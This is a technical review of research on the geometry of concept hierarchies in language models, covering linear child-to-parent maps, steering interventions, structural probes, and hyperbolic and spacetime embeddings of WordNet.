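Shared contexts distort the simplex. If "dog", "cat" and "tulip" each have one context of their own, their vectors are 120 degrees apart. Adding one context that both "dog" and "cat" can follow, such as "the animal with fur is the", reduces the angle between those two to 113 degrees and increases the angle between each of them and "tulip" to 123 degrees. In a larger example with the template "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that the leading axis separated animals from plants and the next separated mammals from other animals. They describe a category by the signs of its members' coordinates on several such axes, so adding an axis can narrow the category from animals to mammals. A category is then a region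 of the space with more and less typical members, whereas in Corollary 10 it is a single point.

The theory assumes that the vector space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be corners of one simplex. The theory could still be a useful guide to small groups of words.

For long contexts, which usually have one recorded next token each, neural collapse would explain the pattern described earlier, in which similar inputs start out close together and later move apart. Zhao and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained to give each input one of eight labels, such as "red circle". At first red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares, and later the eight labels moved towards a regular simplex. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions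 can't have caused the early structure. When the experiment used a nested grammar, traces of the semantic grouping remained at the end, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

These models trained on the same inputs for up to 10,000 rounds, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave open how the result applies to large language models. If large models stop in the early stage, their categories should form irregular simplices with similar members closer together, as the language vectors do.

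Neural collapse concerns vectors that a network computes from its input, while Park and colleagues' polytopes are built from unembedding vectors, which are the same for every text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the internal vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts about, for example, the words' category or the feelings they evoke. The prompts moved different words in different directions, and the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. Because a word's internal vector changes with the prompt, a corner of a simplex can at best represent the centre of that word's vectors.

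## Hierarchy in the inner layers and its effect on predictions

Most of the right angles and simplices described so far are among unembedding vectors, which are the same for every text. To use hierarchy while it processes a text, a model has to rely on the vectors in its inner layers. Nava and Wyart found the tree pattern they had predicted in the middle layers of two small models, but it was much weaker there than in the unembedding vectors. The middle layers might still represent the hierarchy in some other form.

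A category can be present in a model's vectors without affecting its predictions. For example, a simple classifier might be able to decode "mammal" from the vector for "dog" even if the later layers base their predictions on something else. To test whether the model uses the category, researchers intervene by changing the vector and checking whether the prediction changes to match.

### A linear map from child to parent

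In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, published in April 2026, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested both whether a hierarchy can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it. They built trees for locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which names can have several tokens and each entry has one parent. The location tree has 27,971 places at its lowest level, such as Cairo, which is under Egypt, then Northern Africa, then Africa. For people and organisations, GPT-5 proposed names, and the researchers kept those that also appear in the Wikidata database. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and tested each model only on links it had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. The results therefore describe how a model stores the links it knows and don't measure how many it knows.

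Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, estimates a separate linear map for each domain and each level of the tree. One map leads from cities to countries, for example, and another from countries to regions. Let s be the vector at the last token of the child's name in an early layer, and let F(s) be the vector for the parent that the model computes from it in a later layer. F is a complicated function, but near any one example s₁ it is almost linear:

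F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁).

The Jacobian Jᵢ is a table of how fast each coordinate of F(s) changes as each coordinate of s changes, measured at example sᵢ. Averaging the Jacobians over several examples gives a matrix W, and averaging the constant parts F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ gives a vector b. The map from child to parent is then Ws + b.

Eight examples per map were enough because the Jacobian comes from the model's computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, W has nearly 17 million entries, and ordinary regression could not determine them from eight pairs of child and parent vectors. The map for this model goes from layer 12 to layer 21 of its 32 layers.

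To obtain a direction for a parent such as Japan, Sakata and colleagues run the map backwards:

v = W†(o − b),

where o is the model's vector for "Japan" in the later layer and W† is an approximate inverse of W. An exact inverse would greatly amplify any input direction that W almost cancels, and much of what it amplified would be noise. They therefore invert W only along its k strongest directions and discard the rest. They average the results over the examples that share a parent and scale the average to length 1. The direction v points towards child vectors that the map would send to Japan.

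The inverse also allows a strict test, because it can produce a direction for a parent that was not in the training data. Sakata and colleagues split each tree just below its root. For example, they estimated the location maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

### Reading the parent and changing it

To decode a child's parent, they take the inner product of the child's vector with the direction of every candidate parent and choose the largest. Accuracy is the share of correct choices. To intervene, they edit the vector h at the last token of the child's name in every layer,

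h ← h + β‖h‖(v(new parent) − v(old parent)),

where β sets the strength and the factor ‖h‖ keeps the edit in proportion to the vector. For "Paris is part of", they might subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. The intervention succeeds if the new parent is then more probable than the old one.

They compared their directions with two simpler kinds. One is the average vector of a parent's children. The other is the separating direction that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns from labelled examples. Such a classifier cannot predict a label missing from its training data, so they trained it on part of the test data, which gave it an advantage. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B are averages over the levels of each tree.

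| Domain | Accuracy: average | Accuracy: classifier | Accuracy: linear map | Success: average | Success: classifier | Success: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
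| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map did best in every domain on both measures, with accuracies from 0.52 to 0.93 and intervention success from 0.35 to 0.67. After one edit, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, and after another it classified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. An edit meant to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player failed. Such failures may occur because the edit changes only the last token of a name, so later positions in the text can still draw on the earlier tokens.

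An edit that only disrupted the prediction could also put the new parent ahead of the old one by chance. But the averaged vectors succeeded in only 5 to 18 per cent of cases for categories other than locations, which suggests that disruption alone rarely does this. The interventions are therefore good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses something close to these directions when it names a parent.

This result is weaker evidence for a hierarchy. Each level has its own map, and the test scores each link separately, so a high score doesn't require the links to be consistent with each other. The decoder put the Chinese city of Leping in India but got the next link, to Eastern Asia, right. It also identified the dolphin as a cetacean and then placed cetaceans among the fish. A model could pass this test by storing many separate facts about parents, without arranging the tree as a whole. Sakata and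 colleagues also did not measure whether parents and increments are at right angles in these layers.

### Qwen3 14B and the wording of the prompt

Interventions were weakest in the largest of the four models, Qwen3 14B. Its accuracy on test links that all four models knew was between 0.58 and 0.90, similar to the others. But its intervention success was only 0.25 for people and 0.12 for organisms, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.69 and 0.65. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the vectors that influence Qwen3 14B's predictions may not encode the hierarchy linearly.

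Their supplementary results point to a simpler explanation. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt that lists the candidate parents after the child's name. The researchers repeated the experiments with plain sentences, such as five completed examples of "X is a Y" followed by a new name and "is a". The table gives the intervention success for Qwen3 14B with both prompts.

| Domain | Multiple choice: average | Multiple choice: linear map | Sentence: average | Sentence: linear map |
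|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Research topics | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| People | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Organisations | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Organisms | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

With sentences instead of multiple-choice questions, success rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for people and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms. A model without usable linear directions should not respond this well to linear edits. The multiple-choice format may be harder to influence, perhaps because the model compares the listed options with parts of the prompt that the edit doesn't change. Llama 3.1 8B's scores also rose with sentences, to between 0.57 and 0.92.

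The sentences also reduce the advantage of the Jacobian method. In Qwen3 14B, the plain average of the children's vectors worked better than the linear map for locations and organisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the plain average's success for people rose from 0.10 to 0.70. How well a direction steers a model thus depends heavily on the prompt, so a low score in one format is poor evidence that the model lacks the direction.

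### Why a direction can decode without steering

Sakata and colleagues varied k, the number of directions that the inverse map keeps. Accuracy and intervention success were highest when k was roughly 150 to 250, in models whose vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The values they chose for the four models are 4 to 5 per cent of the available dimensions. The best k balances lost information against amplified noise, so it may differ from the number of dimensions that the hierarchy occupies.

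They then estimated maps in one domain and applied them in another, for example using a map estimated from people to produce directions for countries. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs of domains, but intervention success fell sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked.

A direction can identify a category without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose that a city's vector has two coordinates, which are both 1 for Japanese cities and both −1 for Indian ones, and that the later layers predict the country from the first coordinate only. The direction (0, 1) identifies the country of every city, but adding it to a city's vector has no effect on the prediction. The direction (1, 0) identifies the country equally well, and adding it can also change the prediction.

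Most directions lie between these extremes. Let u be the direction that is most effective at changing a prediction. Projecting u onto a random 160-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space gives a direction whose cosine with u is about √(160/4096) ≈ 0.2. An edit along this projected direction moves the vector only a fifth as far along u as an edit of equal size along u itself, which may not be enough to change a confident prediction. Decoding has no such threshold, because it succeeds if the correct parent has even a slightly larger inner product than the other candidates.

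The measurements fit this explanation. For each domain, Sakata and colleagues identified the input directions that its map responds to most strongly, and these overlapped less between domains than within one. They conclude that the directions that influence predictions are largely specific to each domain. If so, these models have no general "parent of" direction that works equally well for cities and athletes.

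They also report that the domains arrange their concepts in similar shapes, but the evidence for this is weaker. To compare shapes, they placed a ball around each concept vector, gradually enlarged the balls, and recorded the sizes at which clusters merged and loops formed. The average distance between two such records was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. However, the hierarchical sets consist of averaged vectors of length 1 produced by the inverse maps, whereas the noun vectors came straight from the layer, and this difference could account for part of the gap. The levels of the tree also separated in plots of the concept vectors, but this might happen only because each level has its own map.

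### Right angles at every layer

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (September 2026), Shang, Tang and colleagues measured parents, children and increments directly in the inner layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models, including members of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Their concepts were classes from ImageNet-22K, a collection of labelled images, that also occur in a list of common words. They took the parent-child links from WordNet and whitened each model's vectors before measuring angles, although the argument for whitening covers only the last layer.

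Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine between parent and child was about 0.72, and the cosine between the parent and the increment was close to 0. The increments of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. The pattern held at every layer. As a control, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept, and the pattern disappeared.

What these numbers mean depends on how they computed the parent's vector. They represent each class by "the centroid over its members", but do not specify whether the members of a parent class include those of its children. If they do, the parent's vector p is close to an average of the children's vectors. For k children with vectors c₁ to c_k and an exact average, the inner products of p with the increments add up to

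p·(c₁ − p) + … + p·(c_k − p) = k‖p‖² − k‖p‖² = 0.

The average inner product between parent and increment is then zero, regardless of what the classes mean. The first two rows of the table below show measured values, and the other rows show values calculated for averages of four vectors of equal length.

| Reference vector | Child and reference | Increment and reference | Increments of two children |
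|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet parent (measured) | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random unrelated concept (measured) | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |
| Average of four orthogonal vectors | 0.50 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Average of four vectors with cosines of 0.46 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.33 |

The last row comes close to the measured values for real parents. Its cosine of 0.46 between siblings is estimated from the random control. If a reference vector is at right angles to two children, and all three vectors are equally long, the cosine between the two child-minus-reference differences is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the cosine between the children. The control's measured cosine of 0.73 therefore corresponds to ρ = 0.46.

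This agreement does not prove that the parents are averages of their children. If Shang and colleagues used separate members for the parents, such as images or texts that belong only to the general class, the right angle would be a real finding. The increment from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent only if the cosine between parent and child equals the ratio of their lengths. With a cosine of 0.72, the parent's vector would therefore have to be 0.72 times as long as the child's. If the two were equally long, the cosine between parent and increment would be −0.37. An average over a varied class is shorter than the vectors it combines, so pooling the members would produce a suitable length automatically.

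The random control can't show whether the right angles are learned or produced by averaging, because an unrelated concept shares no members with the child. A better control would average several unrelated classes into a made-up parent. Until someone runs it, the cosine near zero is weak evidence that the right angles are learned. The similarity between siblings is more informative, because averaging does not produce it and unrelated concepts had a cosine of 0.00 with the same children.

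The comparison between models is also more robust. Shang and colleagues used half of the concepts to rotate one model's concept vectors to fit another's, then compared the arrows between pairs of the remaining concepts, such as the arrow from "cat" to "dog". Matching arrows had an average cosine of 0.91 between language models, compared with 0.49 between a vision model and a language model and nearly zero between untrained networks. Training therefore leads different models to similar arrangements, possibly in part because they learn from overlapping text. Most of these pairs were not parent and child, so the result is about how models arrange concepts in general, not about hierarchy in particular.

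### What the shared geometry of context covers

In a study published in July 2026, Hu and colleagues also examined geometry that models share, measuring how prompts move a word's vector. In 23 models from six families, the vectors of words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than those of other words. They did not measure parent and child concepts.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models share this pattern by using the relations between words in one model to predict how held-out words would move in another. Suppose "sparrow" moves much like "robin" and unlike "hammer" in Qwen2.5-7B. The prediction for "sparrow" in Llama 3.1 8B is then a weighted sum of the other words' movements in Llama, with a large weight on "robin" and a small one on "hammer". These predictions were clearly better than chance in all three target models, and shuffling the weights removed this advantage.

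Hu and colleagues also compared how different models arrange words when the prompts were intact and when the words were scrambled across prompts. Agreement between models was much higher with intact prompts, and higher than the agreement between language models and static word vectors such as word2vec. The gap grew in later layers. The researchers infer that how often words occur together cannot fully explain what the models share. This somewhat limits Nava and Wyart's explanation, but the models may still have learned the shared arrangement from richer statistics of the same text.

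Steering with one fixed vector per concept can therefore only be approximate. If context affects each word differently, adding the same "animal" vector everywhere leaves out the part of the change that depends on the word.

### The balance among the children of a steered parent

Under Park and colleagues' 2024 theory, adding v(animal) must leave the relative odds of different animal words unchanged. Sakata and colleagues checked only whether the new parent overtook the old one, so their interventions do not test this. The direct test is still the one in Gemma 2B, where the odds of reptile words against mammal words held steady on average but not for individual pairs.

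The shifts in individual pairs matter more as the steering becomes stronger. Let x(y) be the inner product of the steering vector with the token y. Adding α times the vector multiplies each token's probability by exp(αx(y)), after which the softmax rescales the total to 1. The rate at which the logarithm of a token's probability changes is

x(y) − x̄(α),

where x̄(α) is the average of x over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering moves probability to tokens with large x, so this average keeps rising. A token gains probability while its own x is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Only the token with the largest x gains indefinitely.

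Suppose that "dog" and "sparrow" each have a probability of 10 per cent and that words for plants share the remaining 80 per cent. Let x be 5.7 for "dog", 4.5 for "sparrow" and 0 for the plant words. These values match the scale of the Gemma 2B results.

| Strength α | dog | sparrow | plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

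As the animal vector is added with increasing strength, the probability of "sparrow" first rises, then falls as "dog" becomes more likely. If the theory held exactly, all animals would have the same value of x, and adding the vector at any strength would leave the probabilities of the two words in the same ratio.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model that reproduces its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average context vector of texts about a concept minus the average for other texts. As the strength increases, most words of the target concept become more probable up to a peak and then less probable, while those most strongly associated with the concept keep becoming more probable. Words outside the concept peak earlier, so there is a range of strengths in which steering favours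 the concept without concentrating the probability on a few of its words. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. The proof uses separate, non-nested sets of tokens as concepts, but the formula above applies to the children of a parent in the same way.

Park and colleagues have since started judging steering by comparing the whole probability distribution before and after it. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, presented at ICML 2026, they point out that the earlier tests looked at differences between scores, and that probabilities can change considerably even when certain score differences stay constant. In Gemma-3-4B, they tested a vector that changes a verb to its third-person form on a text ending in "to build and". Adding the vector in the usual way was meant to turn "maintain" into "maintains", but for a while it also gave substantial probability to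 the unrelated word "to".

Their remedy, dual steering, changes the average unembedding vector that the model predicts instead of changing the context vector directly. For a vector β that reads the concept from the context vector, a small step Δλ has to satisfy

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ,

where ε is the size of the step and Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Whitening uses one covariance matrix for every text, but dual steering recomputes it at each step, so the best direction for a concept depends on the text. Among all context vectors with a given value on β, the method leads to the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones. In tests on verb forms, a change from English to French and several visual concepts, it disturbed other predictions less than ordinary steering did.

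These tests do not cover parent and child concepts either. Park and colleagues' guarantee that dual steering best preserves everything else applies to concepts whose words come in matched pairs, such as "father" and "mother", where steering should move probability from one word to the other. It does not cover "is an animal", which has no such pairs.

All of this applies to the last layer, where a formula gives the effect of a vector on each token. In the inner layers, the effect also depends on what the remaining layers do with the edited vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 100 concepts, the right angles needed for steering without side effects rarely occurred. It describes each concept by a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it. Moving along the axis produces the concept, but how readily a text responds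 depends on its position in the plane, so two texts can react differently to the same well-chosen vector.

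## Tree distances in flat and curved space

A right angle between "animal" and the vector difference from "animal" to "bird" involves only one link of the hierarchy. A stricter test compares the distances between vectors across the whole tree with the number of links between their concepts. In the organism tree, "bird" is two links from "fish" and four from "flower", so "flower" should be farther from "bird" than "fish" is, ideally by a predictable amount. Flat (Euclidean) space cannot reproduce these link counts as distances, but it can reproduce them as squared distances. Some researchers prefer a curved space, in which the distances themselves come close to the link counts.

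### A tree built from perpendicular steps

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) prove that flat space cannot reproduce the distances in a tree with a root and three children. Each child should be at distance 1 from the root and 2 from every other child. The root must then lie exactly halfway between the first and second children, and also halfway between the first and third. That puts the second and third children at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The organism tree has this problem at "animal", which has three neighbours ("organism", "bird" and "fish"), and only a chain without branches avoids it.

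Squared distances remove the difficulty. Put the root at the origin and give every link its own direction, at right angles to the directions of all other links. Each child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step of length 1 in the direction of their link. The path between two words that are m links apart then consists of m perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖x − y‖² = m.

"Bird" and "flower" are four links apart, so the distance between them is 2, while "bird" and "fish" are two links apart, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding.

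Making the steps exactly perpendicular takes one dimension per link, which is six for the organism tree but more than 80,000 for the nouns of WordNet. An approximate version needs far fewer, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If each step is a random vector in n dimensions with an average squared length of 1, the squared distance across m links averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/n). In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 3 per cent of the average.

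If the seven words had independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space, the vectors would be nearly at right angles to each other and about equally far apart. The distances follow the tree only because each child's vector contains its parent's. Distances that follow the hierarchy are therefore better evidence of learning than right angles are.

### Where the parent lies among its children

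The Pythagorean embedding requires more right angles than Park and colleagues' theory provides. In that theory, successive increments down a chain are perpendicular, but the increments from one parent to two of its children need not be. If the parent is the average of k evenly spaced children, and each increment has length 1, the cosine between increments is −1/(k − 1) and the distance between siblings is

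√(2 + 2/(k − 1)).

| Children | Distance between siblings, perpendicular steps | Distance between siblings, parent at their average | Squared distance, parent at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 2.22 |

Three siblings form an equilateral triangle whether the steps from their parent, each of length 1, are perpendicular or add up to zero. If the steps are perpendicular, the parent lies outside the triangle's plane, and the squared distance between siblings is 2, the number of links between them. If the steps add up to zero, the parent is at the centre of the triangle, and the squared distance is 3. No linear change of coordinates can turn the second arrangement into the first, because steps that add up to zero still do so after the change, and perpendicular steps never add up to zero.

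Vectors in real models may lie between the two. Shang and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.30 between siblings' increments, which would give a squared distance of 2.6 if the increments had length 1.

Word statistics predict a different departure from a Pythagorean embedding. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the inner product of two word vectors is f(d), where d is the number of links between the words, so their squared distance is 2f(0) − 2f(d). With f fitted to Wikipedia, the squared distance is 2.79 for one link, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four. It increases with each link, but words four links apart have only 1.4 times the squared distance of direct neighbours, compared with four times in a Pythagorean embedding. Recovering the number of links from these vectors requires stretching the directions that separate the broad branches.

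### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning introduced a method for finding such a stretch in 2019. They applied it to grammar, where a dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a sparrow", both "dog" and "sparrow" depend on "chased", while "the" depends on "dog" and "a" on "sparrow". "The" is therefore four links from "a". Their structural probe is a matrix B, chosen to minimise

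Σ | ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ |,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for two words, dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them, and the sum runs over pairs of words in the training data. In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, a single matrix made the squared distances roughly proportional to the number of links across different sentences.

Hewitt and Manning asked why the distances had to be squared, and Coenen and colleagues answered with the Pythagorean embedding. They also showed that no lower power works for every tree. Suppose a root has many children, each at distance 1 from it. By the formula above, at least two of the children are at most slightly more than √2 apart. Siblings are two links apart in the tree, so this distance raised to the power p should equal 2, which is impossible if p is less than 2 and the root has enough children.

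BERT's trees deviated systematically from the ideal. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a possible explanation of the tree pattern, in which the difference between two words' vectors encodes the relation between them. This cannot fully explain a concept hierarchy, where every link is the same relation. If "is a kind of" were always the same vector difference, "bird" and "fish", both kinds of animal, would have the same vector.

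A probe is also trained on the trees it is supposed to find, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out. If the word vectors are linearly independent, which is typical when there are fewer words than dimensions, then for any tree, even one with its words shuffled, some matrix B reproduces the distances exactly. A good fit is therefore evidence only when it is measured on words that were not used to choose B.

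### WordNet distances in Pythia and Llama 2

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied the structural probe to WordNet in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. They collected 35,352 nouns, trying to choose words with only one sense, and counted the WordNet links between them. Their matrix B projects a model's vectors down to 200 dimensions. They held out about 20 per cent of the members of every category, from the broadest to the narrowest. They then correlated the distances between the held-out nouns after projection with the distances in WordNet.

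They tested Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of text models of different sizes. For comparison, they had a speech synthesiser read the nouns aloud and probed models trained on audio recordings. The table gives each model's score at its best layer.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | text | 13 billion | 0.415 |
| Llama 2 | text | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Pythia | text | 1.4 billion | 0.29 |
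| Pythia | text | 410 million | 0.22 |
| Pythia | text | 70 million | 0.118 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | English speech | 315 million | 0.147 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | French speech | 315 million | 0.126 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | music | 94 million | 0.070 |

The scores rise with the size of the text model but level off between the two Llama models. Even the best score is moderate. The paper describes the score as a Spearman correlation in one place and a Pearson correlation in another. If it is a Pearson correlation, a score of 0.42 means WordNet distance accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the projected distances. For grammatical trees, Llama 2 13B reached 0.82.

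The French speech model is the most revealing control because it had no training in English, yet it scored slightly higher on English nouns than the smallest text model. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound. For instance, "hunting dog" contains "dog", so the two sound similar and are also close in WordNet. Written nouns share words too, which may explain part of the text models' scores, but probably not all of Llama 2's, which is more than three times as high as the French model's. The untrained baseline network was also a speech model, so it does not show how well the probe would do on an untrained text model.

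The test is easier than it might appear because every category has members in the training set. The probe only has to place new nouns in categories it was trained on. Sakata and colleagues, by contrast, tested their maps on branches of the tree that were absent from the training data.

In all the models, the score was highest in the middle layers. Nava and Wyart found a much weaker tree pattern there than in the unembedding vectors, but this may be because they compared whole vectors, whereas a probe can discard most of a vector. Plots of Llama 2 13B's vectors support this explanation. Before projection, the nouns formed many small clusters with only a rough division into broad categories. After projection, neighbouring clusters followed the WordNet tree. The middle layers appear to hold the hierarchy in a part of the space, along with much other information.

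Orhan and colleagues also measured how far this part overlaps with the one that holds grammar, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (identical ones). The overlap in Llama 2 13B was about 0.04, and they conclude that the two are mostly unaligned. But two random 200-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 200/5120, which is also about 0.04. The result therefore doesn't suggest that meaning and grammar are more separate in the model than they would be by chance.

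The number of links may not be the right target. Orhan and colleagues note that a model gains little from representing the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as the one between "dog" and "cat". They trained a second probe that only had to place linked nouns closer together than unlinked ones. It was better than the first at ranking a noun's direct neighbours in WordNet but worse at reproducing distances, and it showed the same pattern across layers and model sizes.

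Another result was that the size of a category did not predict when it emerged during training, which goes against Saxe and colleagues' prediction that networks learn broad distinctions first. For example, primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs and cats did. But this analysis seems to have used a speech model, whose vectors reflect little of what words mean, so it is a weak test of the prediction.

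### Why hyperbolic space has room for a tree

The case for curvature begins with counting. If every node of a tree has two children, there are 2 nodes on the first level, 4 on the second and about a million on the twentieth, which is roughly how deep WordNet goes. Suppose one draws this tree with its root at the centre and each level r on a circle of radius r. In a flat plane the circumference is 2πr, so the circle for level 20 has a length of about 126, and neighbouring nodes are only about 0.0001 apart. In the hyperbolic plane, a surface with constant negative curvature, the circumference is

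2π sinh r,

which grows almost exactly like πeʳ. At radius 20 it is about 1.5 billion. Neighbouring nodes are then more than a thousand units apart along the circle, and about 15 units apart by the shortest route.

Hyperbolic distances also resemble distances in a tree, where the path between two leaves in different branches passes through their common ancestor. If two points are each 10 units from the centre, in directions at right angles, they are 14.1 units apart in the flat plane and 19.3 in the hyperbolic plane. The hyperbolic distance is close to the 20 units of the route through the centre.

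In 2017 Nickel and Kiela used this property in what they called Poincaré embeddings. They placed the nouns of WordNet inside a ball of radius 1 with the distance

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

The denominator in the distance formula approaches zero near the surface of the ball, so distances there grow without limit and leave room for the many specific concepts. According to the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a hyperbolic embedding with 2 dimensions captured the noun hierarchy better than a flat one with 200.

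This large reduction in dimensions matters most when few are available. A language model with thousands of dimensions can approximate a Pythagorean embedding, which Coenen and colleagues suggest as a general alternative to a hyperbolic one. Nickel and Kiela also fitted their coordinates to WordNet itself, so their work shows what hyperbolic space can represent, not what a language model learns from text.

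The same caution applies to systems whose designers chose the curvature. *Poincaré GloVe* (2018) learns word vectors in hyperbolic space. *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025) inserts a trainable hyperbolic layer into T5, an existing language model, and projects the result back into flat space for the rest of the network. Good performance by such a system shows that curvature is useful for its task, but not whether an ordinary model's vectors are already curved.

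### WordNet in flat spacetime

A compact embedding does not even require curvature if the order of points replaces the distance between them. Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, placed WordNet's nouns in Minkowski spacetime, the flat geometry of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. The interval between two events is

Δs² = −Δt² + Δx² + Δy²,

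in units where light travels at speed 1. If it is negative, a signal slower than light can get from the earlier event to the later one. Each noun is an event, and a specific concept has to be later than a more general one by more than the distance between them in space.

Their algorithm places the nouns at random positions in space and sets all times to zero. It then goes through pairs such as "a dog is a mammal" and delays the more specific noun until the condition holds. To find a noun's parent, one picks the event with the smallest −Δs² among those from which a signal could reach the noun. This value is always smaller for the parent than for the grandparent, because in spacetime the direct route between two events takes at least as much time, measured by a clock travelling along it, as a route through a third event. An unrelated noun can still have a smaller value than the parent by accident.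 In batches of 10,000, about 90 per cent of the nouns had the correct line of ancestors, and a repair step then moved the others until all were correct.

The result is a perfect embedding of 82,115 nouns, with one line of ancestors chosen for each. Anabalón and colleagues also embedded the 1,182 nouns under "mammal" without error, including those with two lines of ancestors. The best earlier result they cite for that part of WordNet is a Poincaré embedding in five dimensions with a mean rank of 1.26, where 1 is perfect.

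Perfect retrieval here shows only that three flat dimensions can store this hierarchy when time order helps encode it. The positions in space are random and the algorithm uses only the links, so it would work equally well if someone shuffled the nouns among the places in the tree. The experiment included no held-out words and no language model. Anabalón and colleagues also suggest that all discrete data has a perfect three-dimensional representation, which goes well beyond the one database they tested.

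### Measuring tree-likeness in a model's own vectors

One can test whether distances are tree-like without fitting anything. The mathematician Mikhael Gromov's four-point condition divides four points into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and adds up the two distances. For "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" in the organism tree, the sums are

- bird–fish + flower–tree = 2 + 2 = 4,
- bird–flower + fish–tree = 4 + 4 = 8,
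- bird–tree + fish–flower = 4 + 4 = 8.

Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The hyperbolicity δ is half the difference between them, so it is 0 for a tree. Dividing δ by the largest distance between the points makes it independent of scale. The corners of a square then give 0.29, the highest value four points in flat space can reach. Gromov's definition takes the largest δ over all sets of four points in a space, but *Poincaré GloVe* uses the average over many sets, arguing that the largest value is a poor measure of how well a space can hold a hierarchy.

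A low δ does not establish that the vectors form a hierarchy or that the space is curved. If all points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is 0. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly equally far apart, and their scaled δ would average less than 0.01. The Pythagorean embedding of the organism tree is flat, yet no four words in it have a scaled δ above 0.04. A more direct test for curvature would be to fit a flat probe and a hyperbolic probe with the same number of dimensions to the same activations and compare them on held-out words.

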